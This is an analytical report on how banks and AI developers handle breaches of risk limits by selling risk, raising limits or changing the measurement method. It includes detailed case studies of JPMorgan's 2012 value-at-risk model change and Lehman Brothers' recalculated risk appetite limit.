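# Changing the Risk Model During a Limit Breach: Banks, AI Developers and Independent Measurement

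## Risk models, limits and the three ways out of a breach

Organizations that take large risks usually set limits on them. A bank caps the amount its traders could lose on a bad day. A developer of advanced AI systems promises stronger safeguards once its systems can do certain dangerous things. Both commitments depend on a measurement, and in most cases the organization itself picks the method, gathers the data and interprets the result. When the result is above the limit, the organization can take less risk, raise the limit, or change the method so that the result is lower. A change of method is the hardest for an outsider to judge, because sometimes the old method really was wrong.

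### The basic terms

In this report, a risk model is the method that turns positions or test results into a figure, or a judgement, of how much risk there is. In AI, "model" usually means the system under test, and US bank supervisors use the word only for quantitative methods. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. That definition would exclude a panel of biologists who read an AI system's test results and conclude that it could not help an amateur build a weapon. This report includes such panels because, like a bank's equations, they produce the assessment of risk that is compared with a limit.

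A limit is the level of measured risk above which an organization has said it will take a set response, such as selling assets or informing a senior committee. A breach occurs when measured risk exceeds the limit. Because a breach depends on measured risk, a portfolio can be far too dangerous without being in breach if the risk model underestimates its risk, and a faulty model can put a harmless portfolio in breach.

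The standard risk figure on a trading desk is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small stated share of days, such as 5%. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, defines it as the "worst expected loss" over a given period at a given level of confidence. That phrase can mislead, because the loss should exceed a 95% one-day VaR on one trading day in twenty, and VaR does not show by how much.

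Recalibration means changing a model's data, parameters or assumptions while keeping its purpose. Validation is a check of a model by people who did not build it.

AI developers have adopted looser limits. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. A capability threshold is the level of AI ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or another response. One threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude systems, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic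 damage. Crossing such a threshold changes what the developer has to do next, much as a breach does at a bank, but it does not in itself forbid anything.

### One breach, three exits

Suppose a bank holds a position worth $1 billion with a daily volatility of 1%, meaning that the standard deviation of its daily returns is 1%, or $10 million. If returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, losses exceed 1.645 standard deviations on 5% of days. So:

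95% VaR = 1.645 × 1% × $1 billion ≈ $16.5 million

The bank's limit is $12 million, so the position is in breach. The bank can end the breach by selling about 27% of the position, by raising the limit to $17 million, or by re-estimating the volatility at 0.7%. The last column below gives the chance of a one-day loss of more than $12 million, which is presumably what the limit was meant to control. That chance is 11.5% before the bank takes any of these steps.

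| Way out | VaR afterwards | Limit afterwards | Chance of losing more than $12 million in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell about 27% of the position | $12.0 million | $12 million | 5% |
| Raise the limit | $16.5 million | $17 million | 11.5% |
| Re-estimate volatility at 0.7% | $11.5 million | $12 million | 11.5% if volatility is really 1%; 4.3% if it is really 0.7% |

Only selling changes the risk. Raising the limit doesn't, but someone has to approve the new limit, and anyone who compares this month's risk report with last month's will see it. Re-estimating volatility is less visible, because the position and the limit stay the same while the breach disappears from the report. Any volatility estimate below about 0.73% would remove the breach.

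An AI developer has the same three ways out of a breach. Where a bank would sell, a developer can hold a system back or strengthen the safeguards around it. For example, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced systems in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A developer can also change the threshold, or replace the test used to decide whether a system has reached it.

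The AI version is harder to check from outside. Anyone with a price history can recompute a bank's volatility estimate for a traded asset. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to verify that a system has crossed a threshold. The test may not even exist before it is needed. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a system has passed a threshold. If nobody has fixed the test in advance, it is hard to tell whether a company has changed its test or is choosing one for the first time.

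### Why the re-estimate can be right

Many changes to a risk model during a breach are correct, so a ban on all of them, though simple, would block correct changes too.

Banks have ordinary reasons to change how they measure VaR. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, a 2012 report for the US Congress written after JPMorgan Chase changed a VaR model during a run of trading losses, lists several: a shift in the mix of assets, new information about the assets, and better techniques. Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup had all changed their VaR methods in the preceding years. Supervisors expect banks to maintain their models. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, when a model's performance deviates meaningfully from expectations, banks generally consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it.

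Banks are also more likely to find mistakes in a risk figure during a breach. People have little reason to examine a figure that is well below its limit, but once it triggers a forced sale, they check the inputs line by line and may find a trade counted twice or a broken price feed. If the bank had to ignore the error, it would sell $270 million of assets because of a figure it knew was wrong. If the position was a hedge against another risk, the sale could leave the bank less protected.

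The case so far is easy because there is a definite error that everyone can agree on. Most recalibrations involve judgement. The 1% volatility in the example could have come from the last 250 trading days, of which 200 were calm, with a volatility of 0.7%, and 50 were turbulent, with a volatility of about 1.74%. Leaving out the turbulent days lowers the estimate to 0.7%, which ends the breach. The arithmetic and the new VaR are the same wherever those days fall in the window, but the case for leaving them out depends on when they occurred. If they came at the start of the window and the cause of the turbulence has since gone away, there is a respectable argument for leaving them out, and they would drop out of the window within fifty trading days anyway. If they are the most recent fifty days, leaving them out throws away the best available evidence about tomorrow.

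This freedom is greatest when markets are in distress. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) compared common methods of forecasting market and systemic risk. The methods gave similar readings in calm periods, but in market distress the readings moved far apart, with no obvious way to tell which method was best. A related VoxEU column, *Model risk*, explains the measure of disagreement, which is the highest forecast divided by the lowest when a range of reputable methods is applied to the same asset on the same day. If two methods put volatility at 1% and 0.7%, the ratio is about 1.4. Breaches tend to cluster in periods of distress, so a bank in breach will quite often have a defensible model available that gives a lower figure, and can choose it without falsifying anything.

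One partial check is the size of the change. The Congressional Research Service quotes Christopher Finger, a founder of the RiskMetrics Group, which helped pioneer VaR models, as saying that banks' changes to these models are generally modest and tend not to give "dramatically different results". By that standard, a 30% cut in estimated volatility needs a good explanation, though correcting a large error would also require a large change.

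Another check is to see how much the new answer depends on the choices behind it. In *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, Assa (2026) describes true but fragile conclusions, where the institution got the right answer but small changes in the data or the type of model would have given it false reassurance. In the example, this check means recalculating VaR with a two-year window, then with one that gives more weight to recent days, then with a fatter-tailed distribution. If VaR stays below $12 million in nearly all of these tests, the breach was probably an artefact of the old settings. If it does so only under the newly proposed settings, the result is very weak evidence that the old settings caused the breach.

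Assa also distinguishes knowledge that is good enough to certify from a "working commitment", a view good enough to act on while the evidence is incomplete. This suggests that a bank can treat the breach as real, for instance by barring new purchases, while experts continue to debate the model.

### Those who know the model best

The people restrained by a limit are often the best placed to spot flaws in the risk model. Traders know how their instruments behave and which of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. An AI developer's researchers know which tests their system could pass with a little more help and which tests measure nothing of interest. Both groups have something to lose if the measured risk stays high, but a rule that ignored everything they said would exclude most of their organization's expertise.

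Changing the model during a breach can make it less accurate even when everyone is honest. Suppose that the VaR of $16.5 million is accurate, but only because ten errors in the model cancel out: five overstate the risk by $1 million each, and five understate it by the same amount. A trading desk in breach looks hard for reasons why the figure is too high. It finds all five overstatements, documents them properly and gets them fixed. Nobody has the same motive to look for the other five errors. VaR falls to $11.5 million and the breach ends. Each correction is valid, so a reviewer who checks only the changes will approve them all, even though the model now understates the risk by $5 million.

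### Four questions to ask about a change

An outsider cannot tell from the new figure alone whether the change was a correction or just a way out of the breach, so they have to look at how it came about. They mainly need to know who proposed the change, when work on it began, who approved it, and whether anyone adjusted the limit to match.

When the unit in breach proposes a model change, someone else should look for errors in the opposite direction, although the proposal doesn't prove bad faith, for the reasons above. There is less need for this check when the proposal comes from validators or a supervisor.

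The timing of a model change is informative but can mislead. A project that began in a quiet year, with a documented delivery date, and finished during a breach is easier to trust than one that began the week after the breach. But if the breach exposed the error, honest work to fix it would also begin that week. Managers can also speed up an old project once they notice that it would lower the measured risk, so when the work sped up may be more informative than when it started.

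Approval is a meaningful check only if the approver could have refused. The Federal Reserve guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by experts with the knowledge to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. A reviewer who has the knowledge but reports to the head of the trading desk meets only part of this standard. Haste is also a problem during a breach, when the need for a new model will feel urgent. The guidance accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with added controls such as limits on the model's use.

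People most easily forget to ask whether the limit should change along with the model. If a new model gives figures 30% lower across the board, an old limit of $12 million corresponds to $8.4 million in the new figures. The re-estimated VaR of $11.5 million is still 37% above that, the same overshoot as before. Whether the bank ought to lower the limit depends on what the $12 million meant. If the directors chose it as the most they were willing to lose on all but one day in twenty, it can stay the same under a more accurate model. If they instead looked at positions they were comfortable with and took the old model's figure for them, the limit includes the old model's errors, and correcting only the model lets traders take more risk than anyone decided to allow. Few organizations write down which of the two they meant.

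### What each kind of evidence can show

Official investigators can often compel emails and testimony, so their reports are the best source on motive and on the order of events. But they investigate disasters, not recalibrations that worked, so someone who read only their reports would conclude that nearly every change during a breach was an escape. Accounts from memory need extra care. The Congressional Research Service warned that recollections by JPMorgan staff might be mistaken or biased.

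Statistical studies also cover the uneventful cases. They can show, for example, whether reported risk tends to fall when banks run short of capital, but not why a particular bank changed its model, and an innocent explanation may fit the same pattern. Experiments are better at identifying causes. If researchers randomly assign how the measurer is chosen or paid, they can attribute the difference in results to that arrangement, at least in the industry and place of the trial. How far the result applies to a trading floor or an AI company is a matter of judgement.

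Much of the record on AI developers consists of documents they wrote themselves. These documents are good evidence of what changed and when, but weaker evidence of why.

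## JPMorgan's change of model during its January 2012 breach

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, breached a limit on its trading risk. Two weeks later it ended the breach by adopting a new value-at-risk (VaR) model. The portfolio that caused the breach later lost at least $6.2 billion.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and a task force of JPMorgan's own managers both investigated the episode. The subcommittee obtained emails and recorded phone calls, and published its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013. The task force gave its first findings in JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) and followed with a full report in January 2013. The two groups mostly agree on what happened but differ on why the bank changed the model.

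### The portfolio and its VaR

The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the deposits that JPMorgan had not lent out, about $350 billion. A small team in London ran the CIO's Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The buyer of credit protection pays the seller a regular premium and receives compensation if a company defaults. Many of the portfolio's contracts covered an index of about a hundred companies. Others covered only a slice of the losses on an index, called a tranche. Rivals nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move the market.

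JPMorgan had intended the portfolio as a partial hedge that would gain in a credit crisis, when the bank's loans were losing money. It made a profit every year from 2007 to 2011, about $2 billion in total. According to JPMorgan, that record was one reason senior managers watched it less closely than the desks that trade with clients. The portfolio had no limits of its own and counted towards limits for the CIO as a whole. The investment bank's credit derivatives desk, which traded similar products, had much more detailed limits.

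In late 2011 senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA), the figure regulators use to calculate how much capital a bank needs. The CIO estimated that closing 35% of the portfolio's positions would cut RWA by about $10 billion and cost slightly more than $500 million. As a cheaper alternative, the traders kept much of their protection against defaults and sold more protection on an index of financially strong companies, expecting the two sides to offset each other. This increased the portfolio's net notional value (the face value of its contracts after subtracting offsetting positions) from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

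To calculate VaR, the bank worked out what the current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 264 trading days, about a year, and averaged the worst 33 results. JPMorgan called this average a 95% VaR, although 33 days are 12.5% of 264, not 5%. The average of a group of bad days is worse than the mildest day in the group. If returns follow the normal distribution, the average of the worst eighth lies 1.65 standard deviations below the mean, almost exactly where the 95% threshold lies (1.645). Averaging 33 days also makes the figure less dependent on any single day than using the thirteenth or fourteenth worst result would.

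### Two weeks in January

The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. On January 16 the CIO went over its limit and pushed the bank over its own. Four days later, staff reported the bank-wide breach to the most senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

On January 23 Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The email asking for their approval said that the CIO had developed a better VaR model, which the bank's reviewers were expected to approve by the end of January. On the data for January 18, the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. Dimon replied, "I approve." In its July 2012 account, JPMorgan wrote that management granted the increase "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. So Dimon and Hogan knew roughly how much the new model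 would lower VaR when they raised the limit, and they used the increase as a stopgap until the model took effect.

Meanwhile, the CIO's VaR under the old model rose from about $102 million on January 18, as implied by the 44% cut to $57 million, to $132 million on January 27, 39% above the CIO's limit. On January 30 the Model Review Group, the bank's validation unit, authorized the CIO to use the new model from January 27 onwards. This lowered the CIO's VaR for January 27 to $66 million, $29 million below its limit, although the traders hadn't reduced the portfolio.

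The traders kept buying until March 23, when the head of the CIO, Ina Drew, told them to stop. By then they had built up the vast majority of the positions. Losses were about $550 million in March and about $400 million on April 10 alone. CIO managers assured Dimon and the chief financial officer several times that the position was manageable. They estimated a second-quarter result between a loss of $250 million and a gain of $350 million, with the positive end more likely.

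In late April the bank's corporate risk managers, who worked outside the CIO, began examining the portfolio position by position, and on April 30 they took control of it. In early May they analysed the new VaR model, found errors in how the CIO had implemented it, and brought back the old one. The bank announced a loss of about $2 billion on May 10, and the loss had tripled by the end of the year.

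### How the new model went wrong

The model's developer was a mathematician in the CIO who reported to the traders' manager. The task force found that he had never built or implemented a VaR model before, and that the CIO gave him too little support. He ran the model through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. The Model Review Group described this process as error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the calculations. The CIO had not done so when the bank dropped the model in May.

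The reviewers did almost no backtesting, which means comparing VaR figures with the profits and losses that followed. They tested the new model this way on only some days in a two-month period. The developer told them that a longer test was impossible because the CIO lacked the data. To calculate VaR for a day in September 2011, he would have needed data going back to September 2010. Neither the reviewers nor the CIO's own risk managers objected.

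JPMorgan explained that the review was so light because the bank's procedure was based on the assumption that the unit using a model had the robust systems of a client-facing trading desk. Reviewers might reasonably have concentrated on the mathematics and let such a desk run its own tests. The CIO didn't have those systems, but the Model Review Group still relied on it for the parallel run, in which the old and new models are both calculated and compared. The CIO's risk managers, who should have questioned the results, relied on the traders' side of the business to do the testing. Nearly all of the evidence therefore came from the developer's side, even though the bank also had a risk department and an independent reviewer.

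The best-known error was in a formula that measured how much a rate had changed from one day to the next. One such rate was the hazard rate, the yearly chance of default that market prices imply. The developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates:

intended change = (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet left out the division by two and divided by their sum:

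calculated change = (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If the hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gives a change of 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 4.8%. The spreadsheet's result is always exactly half the intended one. In its January 2013 report, the task force wrote that the error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two".

This mistake might explain why VaR fell by half, but the task force could not establish how far the error lowered VaR, whether it affected every instrument, or when it entered the spreadsheets. It also noted that changes in the estimated correlations would have offset some of the effect. The bank maintained that the new model would have produced a lower VaR than the old one even if implemented correctly, and that the errors lowered it further. If so, the formula error can't have affected the whole calculation on January 27, because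 it would then have caused roughly the entire drop by itself. It remains unclear how much of the $66 million reduction was legitimate.

A less well-known problem with the price data was that some of the tranches traded so rarely that the same price appeared for several days in a row. This made them look perfectly stable in a model that estimates risk from past price changes. The CIO tried to estimate the missing movements from more actively traded instruments, but the task force found the effort disorganized and inconsistent.

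The bank later changed how it reviewed models. The Model Review Group would assess the systems running a model as well as its mathematics, and would analyse the results independently. A new team would check how units used their models after approval. These measures address the faults the investigators found in the review, but they would not by themselves stop a unit from proposing a new model to get a lower risk figure.

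### Why the bank changed the model

The subcommittee's strongest evidence on motive is an internal CIO email from December 2011. It set out how the unit might cut its RWA by $13 billion, $7 billion of it by changing models. People in the CIO were therefore considering model changes as a way to reduce RWA before VaR had passed any limit. By the end of January they had two reasons to want a lower VaR, because it would help meet the RWA target and end the breach.

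The bank had a serious defense of the change. Work on the new model began in August 2011, five months before the breach, and the CIO submitted it for review in November. New international trading-risk rules, known as Basel 2.5, required banks to improve their models. The bank also argued that the old model was too conservative, because the CIO had recorded no exceptions (days when the loss exceeded VaR) in the previous year.

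The last argument has merit. An accurate 95% VaR should produce about 13 exceptions in 250 trading days, and if exceptions occur independently, the chance of seeing none is less than one in 300,000. A year without exceptions is as likely as not when the daily chance of an exception is about 0.28%. Under a normal distribution, this would mean the old model's VaR was nearly 1.7 times too high. Correcting it would cut VaR by about 40%, close to the 44% in the January 23 email.

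There are two problems with relying on this result. The profits and losses used to count exceptions were based on the traders' own valuations of their positions, and stale prices for rarely traded tranches could have hidden some large daily losses. More importantly, the test covered the 2011 portfolio. The traders were building a much bigger and more complicated one, and there was no good reason to assume that the old model would overstate its risk to the same degree. The loss of about $400 million on April 10 was more than twice the old model's VaR for the preceding week, which suggests that by then the model was, if anything, understating the risk.

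The early start also doesn't settle the question, because the December email shows that the CIO already had a reason to prefer lower figures while the model was under development. The task force also found that CIO staff pushed the reviewers to finish during the breach. It saw some evidence that the Model Review Group sped up its work in response and may have become more willing to overlook the operational flaws it had found.

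Later behaviour also supports the subcommittee's reading. In March 2012 the developer of the VaR model sent colleagues an email headed "Optimizing regulatory capital", in which he proposed dividing the portfolio between two regulatory categories in whatever way gave the lowest capital charge. On a recorded call, a colleague from the bank's quantitative research group warned him that the topic was sensitive. The proposal concerned a different calculation, so it isn't direct evidence of anyone's intent in January, but it shows how people around the portfolio thought about risk models.

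The new model seems to have been a real project with a defensible purpose, which the CIO rushed into use because it produced a lower VaR. The formula error need not have been deliberate to cause trouble. It helped to halve the CIO's VaR and stayed in the spreadsheet until May. If it had doubled VaR in the middle of a breach, people would have been checking formulas the same afternoon.

### The limit that nobody changed

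When the bank changed the model, it left the CIO's limit at $95 million. The new model gave half the old figure for the same portfolio on the same day, so the bank had in effect doubled the limit, to about $190 million under the old model, without anyone having to propose or approve the increase.

Scaling the limit in the same proportion as the risk figure would have brought it down to $47.5 million:

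$95 million × ($66 million ÷ $132 million) = $47.5 million

The CIO would still have been 39% over its limit. Staff proposed a lower limit of $70 million, but the bank did not adopt it. The table compares these limits with the CIO's VaR on January 27 and on April 6, four days before the large loss of April 10.

| Measure | January 27 | April 6 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, old model | $132 million | $192 million |
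| VaR, new model | $66 million | $68 million |
| Old model against $95 million limit | 39% over | 102% over |
| New model against $95 million limit (the one in force) | 31% under | 28% under |
| New model against $70 million limit (proposed) | 6% under | 3% under |
| New model against $47.5 million limit (scaled) | 39% over | 43% over |

The $70 million limit would have made no difference on either date. It was 26% lower than the existing limit, but the new model had lowered VaR by 50%, so the CIO's VaR would still have been a few million dollars below the limit. A reviewer who saw that management had tightened the limit as well as changing the model might well have been wrongly reassured.

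The scaled limit would still have shown a breach. It would have been the right limit if the $95 million came from the old model's figures, but not if the $95 million was a deliberate ceiling on losses. In that second case, a justified cut of 40% would have brought the January 27 figure down to $79 million, well below the limit, and the January breach was a false alarm. But JPMorgan admitted that the CIO's limits were inadequate and that its risk managers should have dealt with them sooner, so the $95 million was probably not a carefully considered ceiling.

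Even with the scaled limit, the new model would have missed most of the increase in VaR that the old model showed between the two dates. The old model's VaR rose by 45% and the new model's by 3%, so the ratio between them went from 2.0 to 2.8. With a limit of $47.5 million, the new model would have shown a breach of about the same size in April as in January, although the overshoot on the old measure had more than doubled. A single conversion factor works only as long as the two models respond to new trades in the same way. These two didn't, possibly because the traders were adding positions that appeared to offset each other, which made the result depend heavily on the model's assumptions about which prices move together. To catch this, the bank would have had to keep calculating the old VaR for some months after adopting the new model and ask why the gap was widening.

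It is less certain that a continuing VaR breach would have stopped the traders. According to the subcommittee, the CIO breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times from January through April, and it kept trading through nearly all of those breaches. Most of the warnings stayed inside the CIO, but the VaR breach had pushed the whole bank over its limit, and the chief executive was emailed about it. If it had lasted through February, he would have had to keep extending the temporary increase in the limit, and somebody would probably have eventually asked what the CIO was buying.

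### The measures that kept rising

VaR was one of several measures of the portfolio's risk, and others gave much worse readings. One of these, CS01, estimates how much a portfolio would gain or lose if credit spreads widened by a hundredth of a percentage point. Credit spreads are the extra interest investors demand for lending to risky borrowers. The CIO exceeded its CS01 limit by 100% in January, 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April. Its risk managers considered CS01 a poor guide to this portfolio and planned to replace it, and the bank then stopped using it.

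The objection to CS01 was reasonable, because the measure adds up the effects of a uniform movement in spreads and can mislead for a portfolio that mixes tranches with indices. But as with VaR, the CIO looked for faults in the measure when its results were unwelcome, and kept trading in the meantime.

The other warning came from the comprehensive risk measure, which Basel 2.5 introduced for complicated credit portfolios. It estimates the one-year loss that a portfolio should exceed only one time in a thousand, including the effect of companies defaulting. In late February the bank's calculation for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio reached $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the head of market risk at the CIO, wrote that the new numbers looked like "garbage" because they were two to three times higher than the earlier ones.

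The eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion, and the subcommittee treated the measure as an accurate forecast that the bank had ignored. That gives it slightly too much credit. A one-in-a-thousand loss figure isn't a prediction of what will happen, and if a portfolio loses that much within a year, the likeliest explanation is that the measure was also too low. The more useful comparison in February was with VaR. A one-day 95% VaR can be turned into a rough one-year, 99.9% figure by assuming normal returns and independent days:

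one-year 99.9% loss ≈ VaR × (3.09 ÷ 1.645) × √252 ≈ VaR × 30

Converted to the scale of the comprehensive risk measure, the new model's $66 million becomes about $2 billion, and the old model's figures become about $3.9 billion for January 27 and $5.7 billion for April 6. The conversion is crude, because the two measures treat defaults differently and the CIO's VaR covered more than this one portfolio. Still, the comprehensive risk measure was about three times what the new VaR implied and much closer to what the old one implied. A risk manager who did this calculation would have had a reason to doubt the new VaR model before rejecting the comprehensive risk measure.

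Weiland had reason to be suspicious of a number that had doubled or tripled, because such a jump may well come from an error. It may also come from a portfolio that is growing very fast, as this one was. When VaR halved overnight, the CIO had accepted the result within days.

### The regulator

JPMorgan's routine risk reports to its main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), included the January VaR breach and then the new model, along with the drop of about half in the CIO's VaR. The OCC's examiners did not ask about the breach or the model. The subcommittee criticized them for this, but it also criticized the bank for keeping the OCC poorly informed about the portfolio itself, which left the examiners with little idea what was behind the figures.

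The subcommittee's report suggests in one place that JPMorgan did not need regulatory approval for the new model, and in another that it did. The two statements are consistent if they refer to different uses. At the time, US banks could use one VaR model to manage risk and report to investors, and another to calculate their capital requirement. Only the second needed a supervisor's approval. JPMorgan could therefore use the new model to measure risk against its own limit as soon as its own reviewers agreed, but it would have needed the OCC's approval to use it to reduce its required capital.

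The CIO had two possible motives for wanting a lower VaR. One was the RWA savings in the December email, and the other was ending the breach, which would let it keep trading. Ending the breach was easier because, unlike the RWA savings, it did not depend on persuading an outside body.

The subcommittee recommended that banks be required to tell regulators about any new risk model that materially lowers measured risk or required capital, and that regulators investigate immediately. The reporting requirement would have added little in JPMorgan's case, because the OCC already had the information but did not investigate.

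### What investors learned, and when

JPMorgan's first-quarter results, published on April 13, 2012, gave the CIO's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million. *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, published by the financial news service GlobalCapital, points out that neither this filing nor the 2011 annual report disclosed the change of model. After the losses emerged, the bank recalculated the average with the old model and published the new figure, $129 million.

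Comparing the new figure with earlier ones would not have helped an investor notice the change of model. The April filing showed a CIO VaR of $60 million for the first quarter of 2011, the same as the bank had originally reported under the old method. VaR therefore seemed to have risen by 12% in a year, when on the old basis it had more than doubled. GlobalCapital took the $60 million to be a recalculation with the new model. If that is correct, the two models agreed about the portfolio of early 2011, which weakens the bank's claim that the old one was generally far too conservative. If the bank instead carried the old number over, it was comparing two figures calculated in different ways.

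The subcommittee considered the omission misleading. Whether it broke the rules is less clear. US securities regulations require a company that reports VaR to explain material changes in its method, but they apply to annual and quarterly reports, and the April 13 document was an earnings release. By the time the full quarterly report came out on May 10, the bank had gone back to the old model and disclosed the higher figure. On a narrow reading, JPMorgan never filed a quarterly report that relied on an undisclosed change. But investors trade on earnings releases, and a company that publishes a risk figure in one can mislead them by leaving out why the figure is so low. Newspapers had been writing about the Whale's trades for a week, so many readers cared most about this part of the release.

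Drew testified at the U.S. Senate subcommittee's public hearing in March 2013 that the flawed model had significantly understated the risks in the reports she received (*Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1*, 2013). She also said that members of the London team had hidden information from her. Her complaint about the model is plausible, even though her own unit had built it, because the lower figure in the daily reports reassured the people who had wanted it as well as everyone else.

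JPMorgan kept changing its VaR model for the portfolio, and by early 2013 it was on at least its fourth since January 2012, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. This time the bank disclosed the change in a short note in a supplement to its results, which it had not done in April 2012. It said it wanted to treat the portfolio consistently with similar products in its investment bank, and that the effect on average VaR was insignificant.

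### The penalties

The bank dismissed the London managers responsible for the portfolio and gave them no severance pay. It also took back about two years of each manager's total compensation, the maximum its rules allowed. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012.

In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four authorities: $300 million to the OCC, $200 million each to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and £137.6 million to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. A month later it paid another $100 million to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission over the way its traders had sold huge volumes of credit protection at the end of February 2012. In 2015 it paid $150 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who argued that it had misled them about the CIO's risks.

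Most of the enforcement action had little to do with the VaR model. The SEC's case was mainly about how traders had valued their positions. In an internal review, JPMorgan had found emails and recordings suggesting that the traders avoided marking positions at prices where they thought they could trade, perhaps to hide the full losses, and it restated its first-quarter results. The SEC also faulted senior managers for not informing the board's audit committee, and the bank admitted wrongdoing. US prosecutors charged two former employees with hiding losses but dropped the case in 2017. The OCC did order the bank to correct weak control of its risk models, among other failings. None of the authorities treated replacing a model during a breach as an offence in itself, and it is hard to see how they could have, since the bank's own independent reviewers had approved the change.

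## Two other investigated failures: Lehman Brothers and Credit Suisse

JPMorgan's model change halved its VaR and removed the breach from its risk reports. At Lehman Brothers in 2007 and Credit Suisse in 2020, managers could see a breach in their reports for months but kept the risk. Lehman ended its breach by raising the limit. Credit Suisse's staff doubted one measure and made another more lenient, and the bank was still in breach when the client involved collapsed.

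### Lehman's "binding constraint"

Lehman was a US investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, in what was then the largest bankruptcy ever. The bankruptcy examiner, a lawyer, Anton Valukas, interviewed more than 250 people. He published his findings in the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) and summarized them for Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010).

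Lehman's most important limit was on what it called risk appetite, the money it was "prepared to lose" in a year through market movements, sudden events and trading partners failing to pay. Staff calculated the firm's risk every day and compared it with the limit. One component of risk appetite was roughly VaR scaled up to a year, but the measure also covered risks that VaR left out.

Lehman told its regulator, the SEC, in writing that the firm-wide limit was a "binding constraint" that "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". Its written policy required the executive committee to approve any breach but did not say what the committee should do about one. Some witnesses from the firm told Valukas that Lehman had to end a breach at once, and others called the limit a guideline. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had assured the SEC in July 2007 that the limit was a hard one.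 She later told Valukas that it was not "written in stone" and that breaches caused by more volatile markets were allowable, which is a defensible way to run a limit but not what Lehman had told the SEC.

### Archstone and the 2007 breaches

In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings. The deal was clearly going to put the firm over its risk limit, but management went ahead and then raised the limit. By October, measured risk was more than 20% above the new limit. The firm was persistently in breach during the second half of 2007, until it raised the limit again at the end of the year. It made no systematic effort to reduce its commercial real estate holdings, the main cause of the breach, until the spring of 2008.

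Lehman treated other limits similarly. In late 2006 it stopped enforcing a cap on the size of individual deals because the cap had made it lose profitable business, and by July 2007 it had committed to about 30 deals above the cap. That summer some executives began to worry about whether the firm could fund everything it had promised, and one of them, Ian Lowitt, said that "this is why one has concentration limits".

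Valukas told Congress that Lehman's risk models had accurately measured its risk and shown that it was above its limits, and that management had then changed the limits to suit the business. Lehman also changed the calculation that produced the limit, so this was not simply a case of raising the limit and leaving the model alone.

### How Lehman calculated a higher limit

The finance department worked out how much the firm could afford to lose in a bad year:

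risk appetite limit = revenue expected in a downturn − revenue needed to cover costs, pay staff adequately and earn a minimum return for shareholders

Duff & Phelps, the examiner's financial advisers, reconstructed the calculation in an appendix to the Valukas report. Lehman set the limit at $3.3 billion for 2007 and $4 billion for 2008. If it had applied the 2007 method to its 2008 budget, the limit would have fallen to $2.457 billion, because growth in costs and in shareholders' equity outweighed growth in expected revenue. The table shows the main changes and the advisers' estimate of what each added to the 2008 limit. The effects interact, so the estimates do not add up exactly to the total difference of about $1.5 billion.

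| Assumption | 2007 method | 2008 method | Effect on 2008 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum return for shareholders | 10% of equity | 10% of tangible equity | +$649 million |
| Loss of revenue in a downturn | 20% of client revenue | 15% of client revenue, with other smaller changes | +$676 million |
| Pay in a downturn | Fixed pay falls 6%, variable pay 40% | Fixed pay stays the same, variable pay falls 58% | +$603 million |
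| Other fixed costs in a downturn | Fall 17% | Fall 10% | −$236 million |

Tangible equity is smaller than total equity because it leaves out assets such as goodwill, so a 10% return on it takes less revenue. Some of the changes are defensible on their own, since bonuses do fall in bad years and the new assumption about other costs made the limit stricter. Assuming a milder loss of client revenue is much harder to justify, because a credit crisis had already begun. Lehman also budgeted revenue of $21 billion for 2008, while the median forecast of 13 outside analysts was $19.1 billion. The formula adds most of any extra budgeted revenue to the limit, so an optimistic budget allows the firm to take more risk.

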